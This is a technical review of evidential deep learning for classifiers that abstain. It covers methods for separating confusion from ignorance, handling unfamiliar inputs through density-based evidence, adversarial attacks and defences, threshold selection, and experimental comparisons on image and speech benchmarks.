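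The rule for combining them, which Ronald Yager proposed in 1987, turns conflict into ignorance. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the shares of belief that two heads leave on the whole set, and $\kappa$ is the total of the products of their beliefs in different classes, the combined share is

$$u = u_1 u_2 + \kappa$$

Suppose one head assigns a belief of 0.9 to the digit 4, the other assigns a belief of 0.9 to the digit 9, and each leaves 0.1 on the whole set. Then $\kappa$ is 0.81 and the combined vacuity is 0.82. If instead both heads assign a belief of only 0.1 to the digit 4 and leave 0.9 on the whole set, the combined vacuity is 0.81. The combined vacuity is therefore almost the same for strong disagreement and for a lack of evidence, although a user could inspect $u_1 u_2$ and $\kappa$ separately to tell the two cases apart.

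Sulc trained the network on CIFAR-10 photographs with one label each, then compared its vacuity with the answers of about 50 people for each of the 10,000 test images. Vacuity tended to be higher when people disagreed more, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.28 (0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means the same order). Vacuity distinguished the most contested tenth of the images from the least contested tenth with an AUROC of 0.77.

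The same experiment on text used 1,514 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Vacuity had a rank correlation of 0.35 with human disagreement, slightly lower than the 0.39 for the entropy of an ordinary softmax output. Each task had one training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

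Sulc's main argument for Yager's rule is that its vacuity can be read as an amount of ignorance. Dempster's rule, which is older and divides the conflict out, ranked the photographs nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.26. But on the most contested tenth of the images, its average vacuity was 0.005, compared with 0.044 for Yager's rule. Even 0.044 is very low for a signal that is supposed to mean "I do not know". To abstain on most of these images, a user would have to set a threshold far below 0.5, and would need labelled examples to find it.

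### Answering "A or B"

A classifier that can name a set of classes could return both digits for the 4-or-9 figure, rather than choosing one or abstaining, and leave the decision to a person or another part of the system. The original evidential method cannot assign belief to such a pair, but some later methods can.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance*, start by asking about each class separately. Their network outputs a plausibility $q_k$ between 0 and 1 for each class, and these numbers need not add up to one. The method then multiplies them to find the belief in every combination of classes:

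$$b_k = q_k \prod_{j \neq k} (1 - q_j), \qquad \text{ignorance} = \prod_{j} (1 - q_j)$$

Fan and colleagues use "confusion" for the rest of the belief, which belongs to combinations of two or more classes. With two classes and plausibilities of (0.9, 0.9), the belief in each single class is 0.09, ignorance is 0.01 and confusion is 0.81. With plausibilities of (0.1, 0.1), the belief in each single class is still 0.09, but ignorance is 0.81 and confusion is 0.01. An ordinary evidential classifier with the same two beliefs would have a vacuity of 0.82 in both cases.

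Unlike high vacuity, high ignorance in this method means that no class is plausible, which is the case when a digit classifier is given the letter K.

Fan and colleagues trained a network on ordinary images with one label each. For the images it misclassified, they tested whether the correct class was the one most easily confused with the network's answer. Their method's AUROC was 0.895 on CIFAR-10 and 0.900 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.604 and 0.549 for the original evidential method. The two methods had almost the same accuracy. When their method suggested an average of one extra class per misclassified CIFAR-10 image, 62% of its suggestions were correct, compared with 33% for the next best method.

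These gaps probably overstate the advantage. The original method has no measure of confusion between two classes, so Fan and colleagues used the difference between the two beliefs as a substitute, and did the same with softmax probabilities. They also ranked the suggestions across all images together. Their comparison does not include a simpler use of softmax, which would be to offer the second most probable class for each image.

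In *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) let people supply the combinations of classes. If an annotator cannot tell whether a blurry photograph shows a husky or a wolf, the training label is "husky or wolf", and the network has a separate output for evidence supporting that pair. The researchers call the share of belief assigned to such sets vagueness. In one of their three-class examples, the network has 3 units of evidence for class 1 and 24 for "2 or 3"; in another, it has 3 for class 1 and 12 each for classes 2 and 3.

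| Evidence | Vacuity | Dissonance | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for class 1, 24 for "2 or 3" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 for class 1, 12 for class 2, 12 for class 3 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0 |

The expected probabilities are about (0.13, 0.43, 0.43) in both cases, but the evidence differs. With 24 units for the pair, the network has detected features that huskies and wolves share, but none that favour either. With 12 units for each, it has detected some features typical of huskies and others typical of wolves.

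Li and colleagues do not let the sets overlap, to keep the calculation simple. A digit network with an output for "4 or 9" could not also have one for "7 or 9", which limits the method when one class resembles several others. The KL penalty is important here too, to stop the network from producing evidence for both a set and its members. On one collection of photographs, the average overlap between the network's sets and the correct labels was 63% without the penalty and 95% with it. This overlap is the number of classes in both divided by the number in either.

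The main comparison used several standard collections of photographs, with some photographs blurred and their labels replaced by sets of similar classes. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with ten such sets, the new method's average overlap was 93.4%, compared with 66.9% for a softmax classifier that returned every class above a threshold and 63.5% for an ordinary evidential classifier used in the same way. When each method had to choose one class, the new method was right 82.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% for softmax and 80.7% for the ordinary evidential classifier.

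These results depend on annotators admitting when they are unsure, and on what those annotators know. Li and colleagues give the example of an annotator who knows cat breeds well but not dog breeds, and so would label every cat with a single breed but many dogs with a set of possible breeds. The network would then learn to assign high vagueness to dogs that an expert could easily identify. The experiment also made ambiguity unusually easy to spot, because the images with set labels were the blurred ones. The network may have partly learned to return a set whenever an image was blurry, which would not help with a sharp picture of a 4 that looks like a 9.

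## Unfamiliar and deliberately altered inputs

The training loss determines how much evidence is best for the 4-or-9 figure, because similar figures occur in the training data with both labels. The loss is a sum over training inputs, so it pushes the network to reduce the evidence for digits it cannot classify reliably. It does not constrain the evidence for the letter K, which never occurs in the training data. Two networks could give identical outputs for every training digit, and so have the same loss, while one assigns the K no evidence and the other assigns it 500 units.

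The evidence for the K therefore depends on how the network extrapolates. There is some reason for optimism, because evidence comes from features the network learned from digits, such as loops and crossings, and an image without them may leave every logit negative. But a K consists of straight strokes, as do many 1s, 4s and 7s, so it may still produce evidence for those digits.

Very far from the data, the logits of a ReLU network follow the straight lines $t\,Vx + a$ from the discussion of softmax confidence. Suppose the output activation is also ReLU. If every entry of $Vx$ is negative, the evidence falls to exactly zero and vacuity reaches 1. If at least one entry is positive, the evidence for that class grows without limit and vacuity approaches 0. With slopes $Vx = (3, 1, -2)$, for example, the expected probabilities approach (0.75, 0.25, 0). This is less extreme than softmax confidence,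 which would approach 1, but a vacuity near 0 still means complete knowledge. The loss does not favour negative slopes over positive ones.

In practice, the evidence often falls for unfamiliar inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chen and colleagues, networks trained with the original loss produced about a tenth as much evidence for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones. But the loss does not guarantee a drop for other networks or images.

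### The 2018 tests

Sensoy and colleagues first rotated a single image of the digit 1 through 180 degrees. A softmax network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability in both ranges. The evidential network's class probabilities dropped sharply after about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty rose.

They then compared their method with six others: an ordinary softmax network, an ensemble, and four approximations to a Bayesian network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. In one test, networks trained on MNIST digits were given images of letters. In another, networks trained on photographs of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks were given images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer). None of the labels a network can choose is correct for these inputs, so the ideal output is complete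 uncertainty. The evidential network came closest to this in both tests. On familiar images, it was about as accurate as the other methods, with 99.3% accuracy on digits and 83% on the five photograph classes.

Sensoy and colleagues scored every method in these comparisons by the entropy of its class probabilities rather than by vacuity, which the other methods do not have. For their own method, they used the expected probabilities. The tests therefore show that the expected probabilities became nearly equal, which can happen with plenty of balanced evidence as well as with very little.

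The entropy curves also cover only the unfamiliar images. A network that gave nearly equal probabilities to every input would do very well on these curves, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the predicted label depends only on which class has the highest probability. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) found something similar in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* when they retrained the original method on CIFAR-10. Of the eight methods compared, it gave the most nearly equal probabilities to unfamiliar images but was among the worst at distinguishing them from familiar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

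Failed training may explain part of this poor result. The network's accuracy averaged 75% and varied by 15 points between runs, whereas Chen and colleagues reached 88.5% with the original method on the same photographs. Even so, the retest is a reason not to judge a method only by its output on unfamiliar inputs.

### Training on outside examples

The most direct remedy is to add unfamiliar inputs to the training data. Malinin and Gales did this in 2018 with prior networks, which learn from labelled familiar inputs and from a second collection of outside examples. Shen and colleagues write the loss in this form:

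$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[d(\mathbf{1} + \nu\mathbf{1}_y,\ \alpha(x))\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[d(\mathbf{1},\ \alpha(x))\big]$$

Here $d$ is the KL divergence between the Dirichlet distributions with the two lists of parameters, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and $\nu\mathbf{1}_y$ adds $\nu$ to the parameter for the labelled class. The first average runs over familiar inputs and the second over outside examples, whose target is the uniform Dirichlet distribution. The number $\gamma$ sets the weight of the outside examples. With ten classes and $\nu = 100$, the target vacuity is 0.09 for a digit and 1 for an outside image.

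The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The 2018 version measured it from the target to the output, and needed an extra cross-entropy term to classify accurately. Malinin and Gales reversed the order in 2019 and got better results without the extra term. Shen and colleagues prove that the reversed loss, without its term for outside examples, is equivalent to the loss from the previous section that fixes the total evidence at $\nu$. The term for outside examples is therefore the only part of training that directly rewards low evidence.

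The choice of those examples matters a great deal. If a digit network trains with letters as outside examples, training teaches it to withhold evidence from the K, but a photograph of a cat is still unlike anything in its training data. The letters in effect become an eleventh class whose label is a uniform Dirichlet distribution. Generating artificial examples around the familiar data, as Hu and colleagues did, avoids the need to collect outside examples, but the network still has to extrapolate beyond the generated ones.

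Shen and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with unfamiliar images that included house numbers, clothing and photographs of other classes. They found that prior networks had no clear advantage over a method with essentially the same loss and no outside examples, and that methods trained on outside data were sensitive to the choice of network architecture.

### Evidence in proportion to density

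Another remedy is to measure how common inputs like the new one were in training, and to make the evidence depend on that. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann built this into posterior networks in 2020. According to Shen and colleagues, their concern was that an ordinary evidential network can output any value at all for unseen inputs. A posterior network computes its Dirichlet parameters from

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + N_k\, q_k(h(x))$$

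where $N_k$ is the number of training examples labelled $k$, $h(x)$ is the list of features that the network extracts from $x$, and $q_k$ is an estimate of the density of those features among examples of class $k$. If there are 6,000 training images of the digit 4 and their density at the features of a new image is 0.01, the evidence for 4 is 60. If the density is 0.00001, the evidence is 0.06.

A density has to integrate to one over the whole feature space, so it cannot be high everywhere. It must generally become small far enough from the training features, and the evidence falls with it. The ordinary loss does not ensure this. However, the evidence may stay high for an unfamiliar image if its features are close to those of the training images. The network learns features that separate ten digits, and these may omit what distinguishes a K from a digit. If the K has almost the same features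 as a 4, it gets almost the same evidence.

Carlotti and colleagues use a different formula, which they call density-informed pseudo-counts:

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + n\, q(x)\, p_k(x)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the whole training set, $q(x)$ is a single density estimate for the input, and $p_k(x)$ is a classifier's probability for class $k$. The 1 is again the uniform prior, and other prior parameters could replace it.

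Carlotti and colleagues consider a small region around $x$. The expected number of training inputs there is proportional to $n$ times the density, and a fraction $p_k(x)$ of them should have label $k$. The product therefore estimates how many similar training examples belong to each class. Posterior networks would produce the same numbers if all the estimates were perfect, because $P(k)\,P(x \mid k) = P(x)\,P(k \mid x)$ by Bayes' rule. The practical difference is that Carlotti and colleagues train the classifier and the density model separately, so the classifier can be an ordinary softmax network or even a random forest.

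For the 4-or-9 figure, this formula gives plenty of evidence, split evenly between the two digits, because such figures are common in the training data. For the K, it should give very little evidence for any digit. A user could then tell the two images apart by their vacuity. The evidence also grows with the training set, and Carlotti and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution narrows around the true label probabilities if both estimates approach the truth. A legible digit in a rare style also gets little evidence, because the formula measures how common an input is, not how hard it is to read.

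The result is only loosely a count, because the number of examples in a region depends on its size, and the value of a density depends on the units of measurement. Doubling the brightness scale of an image with 784 pixels divides its density by $2^{784}$. Raw log-densities can also be so low that the computer rounds the evidence to zero. Carlotti and colleagues therefore standardise the log-density by subtracting its average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. The choice of scale determines how low an image's log-density must be before the classifier answers "I do not know". In their CIFAR-10 experiment $n$ is 40,000, so an image of average log-density gets a total evidence of 40,000. An image five standard deviations below the average still gets 270, which means a vacuity of 0.04. At ten standard deviations below, the evidence is 1.8 and the vacuity is 0.85.

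### How well density works

Carlotti and colleagues tested their method on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and spectra from the LAMOST telescope. For digits, the density model worked directly on the pixels. For photographs, they fitted one Gaussian distribution per class to the 640 features of a trained network. For spectra, the familiar classes were galaxies and quasars, and the unfamiliar inputs were stars. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

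| Method | Digits / Japanese characters | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Galaxies and quasars / stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential method | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Re-EDL | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Posterior network | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

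On photographs, the density-informed method roughly matched the ensemble while running one network instead of five. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 96.1% for the ensemble. Its lead over Re-EDL and posterior networks is harder to interpret, because those methods used their own, less accurate network architectures on the image tasks. On the spectra, the density-informed method did worse than the ensemble. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the modest scores there to the similarity between stars and the familiar classes, and to a training set too small for a good density estimate.

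They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the density model, detection was no better than guessing, which the formula nearly implies, since every input then gets the same total evidence. Removing the classifier was more informative. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the AUROC on photographs stayed at 0.90 for CIFAR-100 and 0.97 for house numbers. Detection therefore depends entirely on the density score. The Dirichlet distribution combines that score with class probabilities but does not improve the ranking.

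The combined probabilities can still be overconfident. Carlotti and colleagues measured this on unfamiliar images with a Brier score. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the ten expected probabilities and 0.1, so it ranges from 0 for equal probabilities to 0.9 for complete confidence in one class. Their method scored 0.33 on CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.11 on house numbers, compared with 0.52 and 0.42 for the ensemble. On Japanese characters it scored 0.001. They also multiplied all the evidence for the photographs by a constant. As the constant increased from 0.1 to 10, the rankings did not change, but the score on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.21 to 0.42. A user would therefore need to choose the threshold using real examples, even if the density model ranks inputs well.

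Adding random noise to the standardised log-densities tested how much a poor density model would hurt performance. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 0.96 to 0.95, and a standard deviation of 5 lowered it to 0.90. This is reassuring about random errors, but it does not test for systematic ones, such as a density model rating a whole category of unfamiliar images as typical.

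Shen and colleagues are more pessimistic about density models. In their comparison, neither posterior networks nor a later version of them had a clear advantage over a plain evidential network with an equivalent loss. They report that such methods may perform poorly even with a moderate number of feature dimensions. The CIFAR-10 experiment, which used 640 features, does not necessarily contradict this, because the two designs differ. Carlotti and colleagues first trained the classifier, limiting how sharply its features could change with the input, and then fitted simple Gaussians to the fixed features. A posterior network learns its features and densities together. The number of dimensions may therefore matter less than whether the features remain suitable for estimating density, although no experiment here separates the two explanations.

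### Gated mixtures

A density model fitted separately cannot influence what the network learns. In *GEM-FI*, Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026) try to use this kind of signal during training. Their network combines several evidential outputs using learned weights. It also learns an "energy" score meant to be high for unusual features. A small additional network uses this score to compute a gate, a number between 0 and 1, for each class.

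The gate has a narrower role than its description as a way to suppress evidence suggests. It multiplies the class probabilities $p_k$ by gate values $s_k$ and then rescales them to add up to one:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k s_k}{\sum_j p_j s_j}$$

Shrinking all the gate values by the same factor has no effect because the factor cancels, so the gate can shift probability between classes but cannot reduce the total evidence. A separate density score, from Gaussians fitted to the training features, reduces the total evidence.

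With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method detected images of house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.951. An earlier density-based method by Yoon and Kim, which scales the logits instead of the evidence, reached 0.893. The new method's accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 91.1% for Yoon and Kim's. However, the new method also trained on artificial outliers, while the methods it was compared with did not, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the gate alone.

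### Small changes that restore high evidence

An attacker can also alter an input deliberately, using the gradient of the evidence with respect to the pixels to find changes that raise the evidence. Each pixel may change too little for a person to notice, but the effects of hundreds or thousands of changes add up in the logits.

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues tested their network on images altered with the fast gradient sign method, which changes all the pixels in a single step. As the changes grew larger, a Bayesian approximation called dropout classified the most digits correctly, but it was confident about its mistakes. The evidential network made more mistakes but had high entropy on them. In the test with five classes of photographs, it also had higher entropy on its mistakes than the other methods had on theirs. These results favour the evidential network for abstaining, but the attack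 was mild. It was designed only to cause a wrong label, whereas someone attacking a classifier that can abstain would also want high evidence.

Stronger attacks, however, can make a classifier stop abstaining. *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) describes a digit classifier that is given a picture of clothing. At first the total evidence is below the threshold, so the classifier abstains. As the picture is altered more, the evidence rises past the threshold and the classifier accepts the clothing as a digit.

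In the full test with digits and clothing, the original evidential method answered 96.6% of ordinary digits and only 2.5% of unaltered clothing images. Its threshold looks well chosen for those images, but it also answered 52.2% of the attacked images. Posterior networks did worse, answering 61.1%. A density model offers little protection if an attacker can move an image's features into a region where training examples are common. The attack was less effective against the original method when the unfamiliar images were handwritten letters. The method answered 7.8% of attacked images, compared with 10.7% of unaltered letters.

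### Looking for conflict between altered copies

Barker and colleagues propose conflict-aware evidential deep learning, a defence that needs no retraining. It makes several copies of the input, each with a small change that should not affect the label, and runs the evidential network on every copy. An attack tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels may fail on some of the copies, and the outputs will then conflict.

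The method measures disagreement in two ways. One is how much the Dirichlet parameter for each class varies between copies, relative to its average. The other is how evenly matched the classes are within each copy, an idea similar to dissonance. It combines these into a conflict score $C$, averages the Dirichlet parameters over the copies to get $\bar\alpha_k$, and shrinks them:

$$\tilde\alpha_k = \bar\alpha_k\, e^{-\delta C}$$

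The number $\delta$ sets how strongly conflict shrinks the parameters. Suppose two copies of an image produce parameters of (10, 1, 1) and (2, 9, 1). The averages are (6, 5, 1), with a vacuity of 0.25. If $C$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1, every parameter is multiplied by 0.61 and vacuity rises to 0.41. The expected probabilities do not change, because all the parameters shrink by the same factor.

Because the formula shrinks the whole parameter and not only the evidence, the third class now has a parameter of 0.61 and a negative belief, $(0.61 - 1)/7.28$. For an input with no evidence, vacuity would exceed 1. These values can still be used to rank inputs, but they are no longer shares of one unit of belief.

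The table shows the percentage of images that each version answered. The middle version in each group averages over the copies but does not use the conflict score.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Method | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / clothing | Original method | 96.6 | 2.5 | 52.2 |
| | Averaging over copies | 94.9 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| | Averaging and conflict score | 94.2 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
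| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Original method | 67.3 | 10.9 | 20.0 |
| | Averaging over copies | 60.5 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| | Averaging and conflict score | 54.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 |

Averaging over copies provides most of the protection. The conflict score adds a little, but has a noticeable drawback on photographs. On CIFAR-10, coverage of familiar images fell by almost 13 percentage points, although Barker and colleagues describe the loss of coverage on familiar images as marginal. Coverage of attacked photographs fell by 94%, compared with only 19% for familiar ones, so greater caution alone does not explain the result. The method also loses the evidential classifier's advantage of needing only one network run per input, because it runs the network once per copy. Barker and colleagues consider the extra time negligible.

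The defence also worked against the single-step attack from the 2018 experiments and against random black and white pixels. The hardest test for this kind of defence is an attacker who knows about the copies and looks for a change that raises the evidence on all of them.

### Training on altered images

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, point out that researchers usually judge this training by accuracy under attack, which does not measure whether the network is uncertain about its remaining mistakes. They compared six existing methods and found that accuracy under attack and uncertainty about mistakes do not reliably improve together.

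Their own method, evidential adversarial training, adds a term to an evidential loss. For each training image $x$, it searches for an altered version $x'$ whose logarithms $\log\alpha_k$ differ as much as possible from those of $x$, and then penalises the difference:

$$L = -\log \hat p_y + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL} + \beta\, d\big(\log\alpha(x),\ \log\alpha(x')\big)$$

The first term is a cross-entropy loss on the expected probability, and the second is the 2018 penalty on misleading evidence. In the third, $d$ is a measure of difference and $\beta$ is its weight.

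The logarithms are a sensible choice because applying softmax to $\log\alpha_k$ gives exactly the expected probabilities $\alpha_k/S$. Unlike ordinary logits, they also preserve the total $S$. If an attack changes each logarithm by at most $\rho$, the strength $S$ changes by at most a factor of $e^{\rho}$, and each expected probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. For $\rho = 0.1$, these factors are 1.11 and 1.22. An attack that can change the logarithms only slightly therefore cannot create much evidence or change the probabilities much. These bounds depend on how much the outputs change, and training can encourage a small $\rho$ but cannot guarantee it.

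Sournac and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, using attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The classifier abstained when the entropy of its expected probabilities was high, so these results, like those from 2018, do not measure vacuity. The last two columns give the percentage of images that the classifier both answered and got wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

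| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, attacked | Wrong answers, ordinary | Wrong answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| IKL-AT, a 2024 method | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.2 | 10.7 |

IKL-AT was about as accurate as standard adversarial training on ordinary images but let more wrong answers through, so its uncertainty was worse at separating wrong answers from right ones. The evidential version was slightly less accurate than IKL-AT on attacked images but let fewer wrong answers through. It also had the best averages over ordinary and attacked images in all four of the paper's training set-ups.

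Deliberate attacks remain a serious problem for abstention. In one set-up, Sournac and colleagues found that three strong existing methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images at an error rate of 5%. The evidential version could answer more, but all the methods lost far more accuracy to attacks than to ordinary damage such as blur or noise.

The evidential loss seems to contribute. When the researchers replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy, average accuracy over ordinary and attacked images fell from 71.5% to 69.6%, and the wrong answers rose from 6.7 to 7.9. When they kept the evidential loss but removed the term that compares $x$ with $x'$, average accuracy fell to 20.1%. They take this as a sign that the evidential loss alone is not robust, but the drop seems too large for that explanation. An average of 20.1% means accuracy on ordinary images was at most 40.2%, so this network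 had failed to learn the task even without an attack.

All the images in this benchmark, altered or not, belonged to familiar classes. A network can learn to keep its output stable around photographs of dogs and trucks without learning to assign low evidence to every class when shown a house number, whether or not someone has altered the number to be classified as a truck.

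## Turning evidence into a decision to abstain

An evidential classifier gives every input a vacuity, but someone still has to decide how much vacuity is too much. The simplest rule compares it with a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{answer if } u(x) \le \theta, \qquad \text{abstain if } u(x) > \theta$$

With $\theta = 1$ the classifier answers everything, and lowering $\theta$ makes it more cautious.

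### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that works for one network may be useless for another, because the activation and the regularisation weight both change the scale of the evidence. The user therefore has to set $\theta$ with inputs that the network did not see in training. There are three common targets:

- **An error rate.** Sort labelled held-out inputs from the lowest vacuity to the highest, and compute the error rate among the first $m$ for every $m$. Take the largest $m$ whose error rate is within the target, and set $\theta$ to the vacuity of that input.
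- **A coverage.** If people can check only 20% of the inputs, set $\theta$ so that 80% of the held-out inputs fall below it. This requires typical inputs but no labels.
- **A cost.** Put a price on a wrong answer and on an abstention, and pick the threshold with the lowest total. Suppose an error costs 10 and a manual check costs 1, and there are 1,000 held-out images. Answering 900 with 30 errors costs 400, answering 800 with 8 errors costs 280, and answering 600 with 2 errors costs 420. The middle option is the best of these.

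Results on new inputs will not match the target exactly, even if the inputs come from the same source. A user who needs a firm limit can add a safety margin, as the procedure by Geifman and El-Yaniv does. ReLU outputs can also give many inputs a vacuity of exactly 1, and no threshold on vacuity can separate those inputs from one another.

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues tested the vacuity rule on their digit network and their network for five classes of photographs. Without a threshold, these networks classified 99.3% and 83% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.4% and 76% for ordinary softmax networks. As the threshold fell, accuracy on the remaining images rose and eventually reached 100%. The figures without a threshold slightly understate the method's performance because they count outputs with no evidence as errors rather than as refusals to answer.

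This result shows that vacuity carries some information about errors, but not that it is a good score. The paper does not report coverage for these accuracies or a matching curve for softmax confidence, which might have risen just as fast.

### Vacuity, probability or entropy

The same evidential output provides several possible scores. Besides vacuity, the user could threshold the largest expected probability, or the entropy of all the expected probabilities. These scores are related. Each expected probability is the belief in the class plus an equal share of the vacuity, and no belief can exceed $1-u$, so

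$$\hat p_k = b_k + \frac{u}{K} \le (1-u) + \frac{u}{K} = 1 - u\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

If the classifier answers only when the largest expected probability is at least $\tau$, every input it answers must therefore satisfy

$$u \le \frac{(1-\tau)K}{K-1}$$

With ten classes and $\tau = 0.8$, this limit is 0.22. The threshold on the expected probability already rejects every input with a higher vacuity, so adding a vacuity threshold of 0.3 would change nothing. The bound on the expected probability depends on equal base rates. With a base rate of $a_k$, it becomes $1 - u(1 - a_k)$, which can stay high even at complete vacuity if the class is common.

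A vacuity threshold gives no such protection against balanced evidence such as (49, 49, 49). The table compares the scores for four outputs of a three-class network, with entropy given as a share of its maximum. Some researchers also use total variance to decide when to abstain. It is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution, $(1 - \sum_k \hat p_k^2)/(S+1)$.

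| Evidence | Vacuity | Largest expected probability | Entropy | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 0, 0) | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| (49, 49, 49) | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.093 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.167 |

Total variance has the same weakness as vacuity, since it is almost as low for (49, 49, 49) as for the clear case. Only the expected probability and the entropy lead the classifier to abstain on the balanced output.

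Failed training can produce this pattern for every input. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) describes a CIFAR-100 network trained without a gradual rise in the KL penalty. Its accuracy was 1%, the same as guessing, but its Dirichlet distributions had an average strength of about ten million. That corresponds to a vacuity of about 0.00001, so the network would have answered every input under almost any vacuity threshold.

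The largest expected probability and the entropy can also lead to different decisions. The 4-or-9 figure and the letter K from the discussion of softmax both had a largest probability of 0.56. Their entropies are 37% and 72% of the maximum, because the remaining probability goes mostly to one digit for the figure and is spread over nine digits for the K. If the probabilities are accurate, each label has a 44% chance of being wrong. The K's higher entropy doesn't change that chance, but it does suggest that the image resembles no particular digit.

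The largest expected probability is the natural choice for catching errors on familiar inputs, including ambiguous ones, just as softmax confidence is in an ordinary classifier. Vacuity makes more sense for unfamiliar inputs, provided that the network produces less evidence for them. Entropy is a compromise between the two measures. The classifier needs dissonance or the full list of probabilities to report that a digit is "4 or 9".

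### Softmax as a special case

Hayta and colleagues show that evidential and softmax classifiers are closely related. They define a simplified evidential classifier as one that turns logits into positive Dirichlet parameters, divides these by their sum, and trains only on the resulting probabilities. An ordinary softmax classifier fits this definition: it uses the exponential as its activation and does not add 1 to the evidence.

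This theorem concerns the form of the output. A softmax network's total evidence may still be meaningless, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change the loss.

Their second result concerns training. The original losses average an ordinary loss over the whole Dirichlet distribution. A plug-in loss skips the averaging and applies the ordinary loss once, to the expected probabilities. To compare them, Hayta and colleagues expand the ordinary loss $\ell$ around $\hat p$. The first-order term averages to zero, because $\hat p$ is the mean of the distribution. The next term depends on the spread of the distribution, which shrinks as the strength grows, so for a smooth loss

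$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(p)] = \ell(\hat p) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{S+1}\right)$$

For squared error, the difference equals the variance term of the 2018 loss. Cross-entropy needs a separate proof because it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. For cross-entropy, the difference is at most $1/S + 1/\alpha_y$, so it is small only if the correct class has plenty of evidence.

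| Parameters, first class correct | Averaged cross-entropy | Plug-in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (41, 1, 1) | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| (1, 41, 1) | 4.33 | 3.76 |

The two losses agree when the network is confident and correct, but they differ in the cases that matter for abstaining, when there is no evidence and when the network is confidently wrong. The approximation alone therefore cannot show whether the simpler loss is good enough.

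### A test on spoken commands

Hayta and colleagues tested this on Google Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of people saying one of 30 words. They trained nine versions of the same small network, each with a different combination of activation and loss, five times each. For each version, they found the highest coverage at which 99%, 99.5% or 99.9% of the answers were right, once with entropy as the score and once with vacuity. For the softmax networks, they added 1 to each exponential before computing vacuity.

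The table gives the percentage of all recordings that the network answered correctly. A perfect score would keep this percentage close to the accuracy without abstention.

| Training | Accuracy without abstention | 99% target, entropy | 99% target, vacuity | 99.9% target, entropy | 99.9% target, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, cross-entropy | 97.2 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 62.0 |
| Softmax with KL penalty | 96.8 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
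| Evidential, averaged cross-entropy and KL | 96.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| The same without KL | 96.7 | 94.8 | 89.3 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| Evidential, plug-in cross-entropy | 96.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Evidential, averaged squared error and KL | 96.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Evidential, plug-in squared error | 96.6 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

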